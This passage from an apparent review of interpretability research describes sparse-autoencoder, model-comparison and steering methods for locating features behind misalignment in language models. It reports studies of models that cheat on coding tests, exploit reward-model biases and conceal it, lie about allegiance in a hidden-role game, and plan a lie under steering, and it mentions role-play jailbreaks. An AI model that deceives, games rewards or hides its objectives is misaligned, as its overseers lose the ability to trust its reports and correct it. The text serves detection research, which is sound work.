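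A third task had no reward. Llama read a sequence of steps through a network of 15 connected points and predicted the next one. Some features also correlated with a temporal-difference error here, in this case for predictions of which points were likely to come up later. The best correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of how surprising each step was. Setting one such feature to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. So a feature that resembles a reward signal may be part of a more general way of learning what to expect.

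These results are good evidence that a language model can represent and use reward quantities, at least in small tasks where researchers can calculate the right values for comparison. Demircan and colleagues note that their dictionaries, which were specific to each task, wouldn't suit a general search for reward features. Llama's aim of earning reward also came from its instructions, so the features show how it tracked its progress towards a goal it had been given, not which goals it would pursue without one.

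## Ranking features by comparing two models or two answers

When a model behaves badly after extra training, its developers usually still have the earlier version, so they can run both versions on the same prompts and rank features by how much their activity differs. This method, called model comparison, needs neither a reward signal nor a simulator. Wang and colleagues used it to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

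### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, the model after pre-training and before any training as an assistant. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token, and was trained on about 136 billion tokens. They expected the concepts that govern how a model generalises to form during pre-training, so they used the same dictionary for every later version of the model. Each feature therefore has the same direction in every version, and its activity can be compared directly between them.

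They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on nine datasets of about 6,000 examples each. Eight contained obviously wrong advice, on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and the ninth contained insecure code. They ran the original model and each copy on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature i they calculated

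Δᵢ = (average strength after fine-tuning) − (average strength before)

The averages covered all 44 prompts and every token except those in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers averaged Δᵢ over the nine copies and ranked the features by the result.

Steering with all 2.1 million features and grading the answers was impractical, so the researchers tested only the top 1,000. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 to find the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Their final list was the ten features with the largest effects.

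The toxic persona feature had the largest effect of all, but it ranked only tenth by increase in activity. The other nine features on the final list ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. Ranking by increase was good enough to produce a shortlist here, but someone who read only the first 100 descriptions would have missed six of the ten features that mattered.

Several of the ten features related to sarcasm, including one for satrical bad advice and one for sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but did not increase factual errors, while steering with sarcasm feature 31 did produce factual errors.

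### What the toxic persona feature detected

In web text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested the feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. Its peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted character from ordinary prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other kinds of jailbreak (AUROC 0.93).

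To find out why training on bad car advice would strengthen such a feature, the researchers steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss is lower when the model gives the training answers a higher probability. Steering lowered the loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost every good-advice one. Fine-tuning reduces this loss, so training on bad advice would tend to strengthen a persona that the model had already learned. The persona came with many other behaviours, which would explain why misalignment spread beyond cars.

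The change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones that Wang and colleagues examined. When they fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when misalignment scores were still 0%. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% for misalignment too. That model misbehaved on other tests, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have.

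These results support using the feature as an early warning, but only for problems that resemble the one Wang and colleagues used to find it. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people. Some of those models gave slightly incoherent and sometimes misaligned answers, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The researchers think this is a separate phenomenon, in which case a monitor that tracked only this feature would miss it.

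Their procedure also relied on 44 prompts chosen to elicit the bad behaviour, which a real search may not have. They therefore repeated the ranking without those prompts, using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Of the other six features, four ranked between 316th and 795th and two fell outside the top 1,000.

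Someone reading the top 100 descriptions would therefore have seen four of the most important features without knowing what misbehaviour to look for. They would still have had to pick those four out from the other 96, and the steering stage requires a way to recognise bad answers. The fine-tuning datasets were also deliberately bad, so this is a weaker test than searching for an objective nobody expected.

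### Features that lost activity

Ranking features by how much their activity increased leaves out those that training suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The researchers steered the misaligned models towards each one to test whether this would restore good behaviour.

Steering with the feature that had fallen the most worked best, bringing both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other features that realigned the models made them more incoherent.

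OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. In web text it was most active on instructional, explanatory writing. In conversations it was strongest at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, where it was more active than any other feature in the dictionary. Steering towards it made answers clear and practical, and steering away from it made them whimsical and abstract. Several of the other effective features also involved answering questions or giving advice.

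Many of the features that were good at restoring alignment caused only limited misalignment when the researchers steered the original model away from them. The toxic persona feature could both restore alignment and cause misalignment. OpenAI interprets these results to mean that the persona features drive the misbehaviour and the assistant features protect against it. A search for the feature behind a new goal could therefore miss part of the explanation if it considered only what training had added.

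### Replication in four smaller models

Vetter and colleagues applied the method to four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, rather than with the original model.

This choice of reference changes the ranking. Suppose a feature for medical vocabulary has an average strength of 0.2 in the original model and 1.0 after either kind of medical fine-tuning. Its increase of 0.8 over the original might put it near the top of the ranking, but it drops out when the reference is the copy trained on good advice, where its strength is also 1.0.

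Most of the top 200 features in each field still had nothing to do with alignment and tracked things like conversation layout or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had grown in all four models, while features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity had shrunk. The researchers read the descriptions and picked 126 features that seemed relevant to misalignment.

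Steering an aligned model with these features produced misalignment in 25 of the 126 cases, or 20%. A feature's rank by change in activity had no correlation with how well it steered. The descriptions were more useful. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same top 200. These produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. Because the random features came from the same shortlist, this comparison shows the value of reading the descriptions but doesn't test the value of ranking by change. The researchers also knew what sort of misbehaviour they were looking for when they read the descriptions.

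Restoring suppressed features also reduced misalignment here. Steering towards one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.25% in the medical version of Gemma 2. But the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign the models across the three fields.

A feature that causes misalignment under steering can become more active during training without the model becoming coherently misaligned, which complicates using such features as an early warning. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated 23 of the features that caused misalignment, and found many about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 pages. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models often just produced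 text resembling web pages. Cleaned-up versions of such pages, arranged as prompts and answers, caused at most 4.6% misalignment, with 32% incoherence. New answers that a language model wrote on the same themes caused up to 10.8% misalignment, with 5% incoherence.

### Comparing two answers from one model

Comparing two models requires a second, better-behaved version of the model, and the features that change the most may not affect the behaviour in question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address both problems by comparing a bad answer with a good one from the same model, using attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer.

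Take a prompt that sometimes gets a misaligned answer, and let L be the model's loss on that answer. At one token of the prompt, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts and d is a feature's direction, with length 1. Setting the feature to its average changes the activation to

a − ((a − ā)·d)d

If the feature helped to produce the answer, this ablation makes the answer less likely, and the loss rises. Measuring that rise separately for 2 million features would mean running the model 2 million times. The gradient g provides a shortcut, because it gives the slope of the loss in every direction of activation space. A small change in the activation changes the loss by approximately the dot product of g with that change. For the ablation above, this gives

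δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The researchers calculate g once for each answer and then need only two dot products per feature. The value of δ is large and positive if the feature is well above its average on this prompt and strengthening it would make the answer more likely (g·d is negative). They average δ over the tokens of the prompt.

Many features contribute to any fluent answer, good or bad. To cancel these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculate δ again for an acceptable answer to the same prompt and subtract it. The model reads the prompt before it writes either answer, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ:

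δ_bad − δ_good = −((g_bad − g_good)·d)((a − ā)·d)

For example, suppose fine-tuning on bad health advice has raised three features by 3, 2 and 1, and that on one prompt they exceed their long-run averages by the same amounts. Model comparison would rank them in that order. Attribution might give the following:

| Feature | Above average by | g·d, bad answer | g·d, good answer | δ_bad | δ_good | Difference |
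|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full sentences | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Contempt for the user | 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The medical feature changed the most, but its gradient is zero, meaning a small change in it wouldn't make either answer more or less likely, so it drops out. The sentence feature contributes the most to the bad answer, but it contributes just as much to the good one, so it cancels out when we subtract. The contempt feature ranks first, even though it changed the least.

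A feature can be important even when its gradient is close to zero, because the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the feature's strength, which is 6 here and 0 on average. The slope at 6 is about −0.0025, so the estimated increase in loss from setting the feature to its average is 0.0025 × 6 ≈ 0.015. The loss actually rises from 0.002 to 0.693, nearly 50 times as much. The estimate is too low because the answer is already so likely at 6 that small changes in the feature barely affect the loss. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the approximation is poor in such cases. They used it anyway, but mention more careful variants such as integrated gradients, which average the slope along the path between the two strengths.

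### Two behaviours with the same top feature

They tried the method on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the average difference in attribution. The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs for it.

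In each case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top 100 features by attribution. They pushed the misbehaving model away from each feature and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. In both cases, more of the attribution features changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This makes sense, because attribution estimates which features made examples of the bad behaviour likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to widen after broader training, which would change many features unrelated to the behaviour.

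The same feature came first in both rankings. Steering the well-behaved models with it raised misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other feature on either shortlist. It was most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary answers, so they called it the "provocative" feature. They had not expected such different behaviours to share a top feature. The surprise was only about the cause, because they had chosen both behaviours in advance and collected examples of them.

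Attribution is therefore best for explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It also works only if the model behaves badly on some runs of a prompt and not others, because a model that pursued an unwanted goal on every run would provide no good answers to compare with the bad ones.

### Longer training and crosscoders

Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their search was fairly easy. The fine-tuning was brief, so the two versions of GPT-4o still represented most things in the same way and one dictionary could work for both. The training data was also narrow, so they could reasonably expect misalignment to be among the most prominent changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes a related point in its title. A goal that emerged during a long and varied training run might be much harder to distinguish from the other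 changes.

A longer run might also create concepts that the old dictionary lacks. Comparing activity within a fixed dictionary can show which existing features grew or shrank, but it can't identify new ones, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. They and Wang's team suggest using crosscoders to find new features.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature j has a single strength fⱼ on a given input but two directions, one for each model:

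h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat

If a concept exists only in the chat model, training should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore rank features by relative norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A value of 1 means the feature exists only in the chat model, 0 means it exists only in the base model, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. Features near 1 would be the obvious place to start looking for a goal that training created.

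Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features scoring near 1 aren't new. The original crosscoder's L1 penalty on each feature is the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can make features falsely look new in two ways.

The first, complete shrinkage, is the crosscoder's version of the shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept contributes 5 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty weight is 1. As in the single-model case, the best reconstruction is half a unit below the true value, or zero if the result would be negative. The crosscoder therefore represents the concept at 4.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is 1, which marks the concept as new, although the base model had a weak form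 of it.

The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two duplicates. If both models represent a concept in the same way, a single shared feature with directions of length 1 adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add f + f = 2f. If training produces the separate features, they look like one concept that the chat model gained and another that it lost. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with directions that matched exactly.

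To detect both problems, they calculated how much of each supposedly new feature's chat direction was needed to best explain the base model's activations, and divided this by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, to find duplicates, and for the part it had missed, to find shrunken features.

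They then trained two crosscoders on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 version produced more than 3,000 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but many had ratios similar to those of shared features. The other version used BatchTopK, which limits how many features are active and doesn't penalise the lengths of their directions. A duplicate feature then takes up a second place among the active features, so training discourages duplicates. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed almost no sign of either problem and found more features that were truly specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of refusal.

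Another option is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Anything that both models represent identically cancels out before training begins. For the small model in that study, the SAE takes 960 numbers per token as input, half of the 1,920 a crosscoder takes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different designs, which could help when no earlier version of a model is available.

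### One dictionary for a whole reinforcement-learning run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, deal with changing representations by training one SAE on activations from every stage of training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO and saved 13 versions over 600 steps. They then trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 features on the combined activations and applied it to every version. Each feature has the same direction throughout because the SAE stays fixed. The SAE could also, in principle, include a concept that emerged during training, since its training data includes activations from the later versions.

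The features changed gradually, and the substantial changes were mostly in about ten of them. The ones that grew the most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps and the symbols that mark off equations. The ones that shrank were active on the objects and units in the problems and on connecting phrases. When Du and colleagues ranked features by how closely they followed the reward, formatting features again ranked highest.

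The model earned the reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required marker. To separate these requirements, the researchers measured strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it has the marker, and lenient accuracy, which ignores formatting. They then steered the original model with the features that had grown.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the marker |
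|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

In this test, steering recovered all of the strict-accuracy gain from training, although the abstract gives a figure of around 80%. Most of the gain came from presenting answers in the form the grader accepted. This is a fairly clear case of features revealing what a model had learned from a reward, but the researchers had written the formatting rule into the reward themselves.

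Du and colleagues also identified features involved in arithmetic. Ablating them in the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating formatting features changed it by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model kept these features active as it worked through a problem, whereas in the original model their activity faded. A search that kept only features with strong steering effects, as Wang and colleagues' did, could have discarded the arithmetic features. It might also miss a goal that depends on a process sustained over many tokens.

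In one heavily trained run, the model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it had learned to output only the answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems. This shortcut was visible in the length of the answers, but the arithmetic features remained stable throughout.

The dictionary left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. It was trained only on the last token of each prompt, so it could easily miss a goal represented elsewhere. The researchers also describe an artificial test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it.

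### Can a language model do the comparison?

A much simpler approach is to give both models' answers to a language model and ask how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) method, using pairs of models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. For the baseline, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, then the researchers grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group. For the SAE method, they ran the same answers through a separate reader model and ranked its features by how often they were active for each model. Neither method had access to the activations of the models being compared.

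They checked each reported difference on 500 new prompts, using a language model as the judge. Frequency is how often the difference applies to a pair of answers, and accuracy is how often it points to the correct model when it does apply. Earlier work combined the two into a single score, which can mislead. A difference that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 10 points. One that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time also scores 10 points (55 − 45), but it is barely better than guessing.

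The two methods did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and a language model's ratings of how interesting their findings were. The baseline's descriptions were more general. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline reported that the newer one organised information in tables, while the SAE method reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. The researchers confirmed the increase in tables with a text search, which found them in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

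Both methods also detected emergent misalignment in a copy of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The baseline found that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This was accurate every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts (about 17 of 500). Only the baseline detected that the model's average answer had shortened from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method detected more of the financial content, such as a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies.

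Neither method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both identified side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that it appeared rarely and inconsistently even on those. They think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

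Their result therefore challenges SAE methods that only read a model's output, including the one that Yan and colleagues used on Diplomacy transcripts, where the summarizer found patterns that the features missed. It is weaker evidence against comparing activations directly. Wang and colleagues' persona feature became more active while the score on their evaluation was still 0%, which suggests that activations can contain evidence that answers don't, at least on those 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues also say that SAEs gave them quicker progress than simpler ways of finding directions in activations, but they base this on experience, not a measured comparison. When a search starts with two models and no particular suspicion, it makes sense to have a language model read the answers first, since this takes little compute and requires no dictionary, and then to compare features for whatever the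 answers don't reveal.

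## Checking what a candidate feature means and whether the agent pursues it

A ranking produces only a list of feature numbers, so a person, or more often a language model, has to work out what each candidate feature detects. The resulting description may be wrong. Even a correct one doesn't settle the harder question of whether the agent pursues what the feature detects, because an agent can detect coins without seeking them.

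### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually start by collecting passages where a feature is active. They ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, then score the description by how well a second model can use it to predict the feature's activity on new passages, as in Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability test.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a careful version of this procedure on GPT-2. Two language models write descriptions of a feature after seeing up to ten of the passages that activate it most strongly and five from each quarter of its activation range, which guards against the error in CoinRun's buzzsaw label. Each model then tests the other's descriptions on up to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A harder test uses passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with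 a similar direction is active. For example, if a feature detects dogs but is labeled "animals", the label would do well against random passages, since few of them mention animals, but it would wrongly predict that the feature is active on passages about cats.

Other labels describe what a feature does to the output. A language model's last step multiplies its activation by a matrix U, which has one row per token, to get a score for every possible next token. For a feature with direction d, the product

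U·d

gives the amount that each unit of the feature's strength adds to each token's score. If the largest entries belong to "coin", "gold" and "treasure", the feature promotes words about money. This takes almost no computing, but it ignores the layers between the feature and the output, so it is less reliable for features in the middle of a network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing both kinds of description on new examples and on near misses.

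Researchers also check some labels by hand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs. It was not active on a misspelling in ordinary English. The researchers concluded that the feature represents errors in code.

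For four features with simple meanings, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 activations of each. The labels fitted strong activations well and weak ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming features after their strongest examples creates false confidence, because the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time this feature is active. Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a fair reply for the bridge, but a weaker one for a goal search, because a betrayal feature might activate strongly on betrayals in novels and only weakly when the model itself is deceiving someone.

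### Features that are inactive when they should be active

Someone who reads only the passages that activate a feature can't tell which similar passages fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. They didn't show GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, because in early trials the descriptions were sometimes too general and made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

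Researchers tested features from a dictionary of about a million and found 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages meant to resemble their real examples, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate their features with real examples and unrelated text, then judged them without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real examples as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples.

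The true rate of unreliable features may be higher. The test excluded 79% of the features in this dictionary because they were too rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages. Features for unusual goals would probably be among those excluded. Features in larger dictionaries were also less sensitive on average, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. A searcher who enlarges the dictionary to catch rarer concepts therefore gets features that miss more cases.

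One known reason a general feature fails to activate where it should is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates instead. Changing the number of active features per token doesn't solve this. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that dictionaries with few active features tended to learn first-letter features that were precise but missed many words, while dictionaries with many active features tended to learn ones that caught more words but were less precise.

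### Labels that mistake a cue for a concept

A feature can also be active on the expected text because it responds to particular words rather than to the concept it seems to represent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between reasoning and other text, which earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning features. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "but", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

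A language model searched for counterexamples to the remaining features. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the features, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the features stopped activating. No feature passed all of the tests.

Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty favours such cues. Suppose that in reasoning text the word "wait" contributes 2 along a single direction. The reasoning also contributes 2 in total, but it takes many forms, so it is spread over 100 perpendicular directions at 0.2 each (√(100 × 0.2²) = 2). With λ = 1, shrinkage reduces every strength by up to 0.5, so the dictionary records the word as 1.5 and each of the 100 parts of the reasoning as 0, even though the word and the reasoning were equally large in the activation.

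The same might happen to a goal. A model that tries to please its grader could do so differently on every task, while a stock phrase that goes with the habit stays the same, so the phrase would rank above the goal.

### Scanning labels for deception and power-seeking

If every feature has a label, a searcher can look through the labels for words such as "deception". Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts and used the labels to interpret the results. They gave Claude a text about the concept of interest and listed the most active features. Many of these were about punctuation or individual words, so they used several prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They then removed any that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else.

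The researchers found features for self-improving AI, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy. The text that activated these features most strongly was mostly ordinary writing about people, such as a company that changes its terms after a takeover or an army too weak to strike back. When the researchers raised the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed strength, Claude used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. They also asked Claude about itself and looked at which features were active, excluding those that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts, entrapment and an AI that threatens humanity.

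Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from this. A model trained on stories of betrayal and killer robots should have features for them, and knowing about lies is different from telling them. A feature for dangerous AI might be active because the model is explaining that it is harmless. In one of their own results, when a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content. A label scan would list this feature as a danger, but here it helped the model refuse.

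The search did find a feature for internal conflict that the researchers say they might not have predicted. When asked to forget a word, Claude would claim to have forgotten it, which is impossible for a model of this kind. The feature was active just before the answer, and raising it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. The researchers already knew the claim was false, so the feature gave them a lead on the cause of a known behaviour.

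In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested label scans on models that were lying. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side, gave each model that role, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one feature, for secrecy, was reliably active. They also tried more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Turning them down to the minimum didn't stop the lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

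They call these results preliminary, and some models played only twice. But the pattern fits Templeton and colleagues' warning. The labels come from text about deception, which a false statement of allegiance doesn't resemble. The dictionary may also lack a feature for what the model was doing.

### Forty-three features for concealment

A searcher can compare answers in which a model hides something with answers in which it confesses, instead of trusting feature labels. An independent researcher did this with a public version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit a reward model's biases and hide that it did so. The researcher took 3,573 pairs of answers from the data released with the model. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other admitted it. The researcher ran each answer through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations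 over the answer's tokens, passed the average through a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, and tested each feature for a difference between the two groups.

With so many tests, chance alone would produce about 3,300 features below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The researcher reports that 43 features passed, but the count is a little uncertain because one of the five example features has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high to pass.

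The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation. The tokens outside the answer may have diluted it. If the answer makes up 100 of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 1 in the answer shrinks to 0.1 in the overall average. The prompts are the same within each pair, so a paired test could remove the variation between prompts. The write-up describes a paired test, but the published code compares the two groups as if they were unrelated, which leaves that variation in as noise.

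Averaging before using the dictionary can also hide a feature. Suppose a feature's reading, before negative values are set to zero, is 5 on one token and −1 on nine others. Reading each token separately shows the feature active on one token. But the average reading is (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, so averaging first records the feature as inactive for the whole answer.

To find out which differences came from the training, the researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama. One feature differed by 0.0168 in the trained model and by almost nothing in the original, so training had apparently created the difference. Another differed by 0.0398 in the trained model and 0.0200 in the original, so about half the difference was there before the model learned to hide anything. A third, which hadn't passed the correction but kept reappearing, differed more in the original model than in the trained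 one.

Two of the 43 features had readable examples. One was most active on stock phrases in which a chatbot describes itself, and the other on answers that praise the question and then change the subject. Both are ways of evading a question. The researcher didn't steer or ablate any feature, and treats the findings as correlations. On another 57,000 examples, the concealment features showed no difference between answers that exploited the reward model and answers that didn't. So they seem to detect how evasive answers are worded, and finding them wouldn't reveal what the model was hiding.

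### The controls a steering result needs

The next step would be to steer with such features, but steering can greatly change behaviour for reasons unrelated to a feature's meaning. When He et al. steered Qwen models with a random feature as a control, refusal rates fell close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Someone searching for a feature that makes a model comply with dangerous requests could have mistaken that random feature for a meaningful one.

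Random directions don't always do this. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding to them, reports that rotating within a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect on five of six models. The effect of random directions depends on the model and the method, so each study has to measure that effect in its own setup.

One random feature isn't enough for comparison, because random features differ. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) repeated its random selection 32 times on Gemma 2 2B to get a distribution of success rates. A feature chosen in advance would beat all 32 random features by luck 1 time in 33, or about 3% of the time. But if a searcher tries 100 candidates and reports the best, that one would beat all 32 by luck 100 times in 132, or 76% of the time, so the fair comparison is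 with the best of 100 random features.

The random features also have to come from a pool that suits the claim being tested. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers collected 112 features that had changed whether a model revealed a secret key, and compared the ten that appeared most often with 100 random groups of ten drawn from the rest. This tests whether the top ten are better than other features that had already changed an answer, but not whether they are better than features in general.

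Steering tests also need a limit on incoherent output. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), steering an agent towards honesty worked best at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5 the agent was dishonest less often, but it was also honest less often, and more of its runs ended in invalid output. A researcher who measured only dishonesty would have chosen 2.5.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that some features need more steering than others to produce the same effect, depending partly on how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary. A steering strength that is too weak for one feature can therefore break the model when used on another. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) questions how much steering can confirm about a feature's label if each feature has its own best strength and unexpected side effects.

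Steering a feature both up and down helps rule out general damage to the model. When Templeton and colleagues raised the code-error feature to three times its maximum, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they pushed it to minus five times its maximum, Claude responded to a buggy program by printing the output the program would have produced without the bug. General damage would be unlikely to produce two opposite effects that both fit the label.

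Steering alone doesn't show that the model uses the feature in normal operation, because it often pushes a feature far beyond its usual range. When set to 20 times its maximum activation, a feature for hatred and slurs made Claude alternate between racist rants and self-condemnation, and Templeton and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the model would normally say such things. Researchers therefore also need to ablate the feature in the unsteered agent, where it activates at its natural strength, and see whether behaviour the agent already shows goes away.

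### Three agents with the same coin feature

Suppose three agents stand in the middle of a corridor, and each has a feature f that equals 1 when the coin is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. Each agent computes a score s and goes right if s is positive and left if it is negative:

Seeker: s = 2f − 1

Avoider: s = 1 − 2f

Runner: s = 1

The seeker goes to the coin, the avoider goes away from it, and the runner always goes right, like the CoinRun agents.

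| Test | Seeker | Avoider | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
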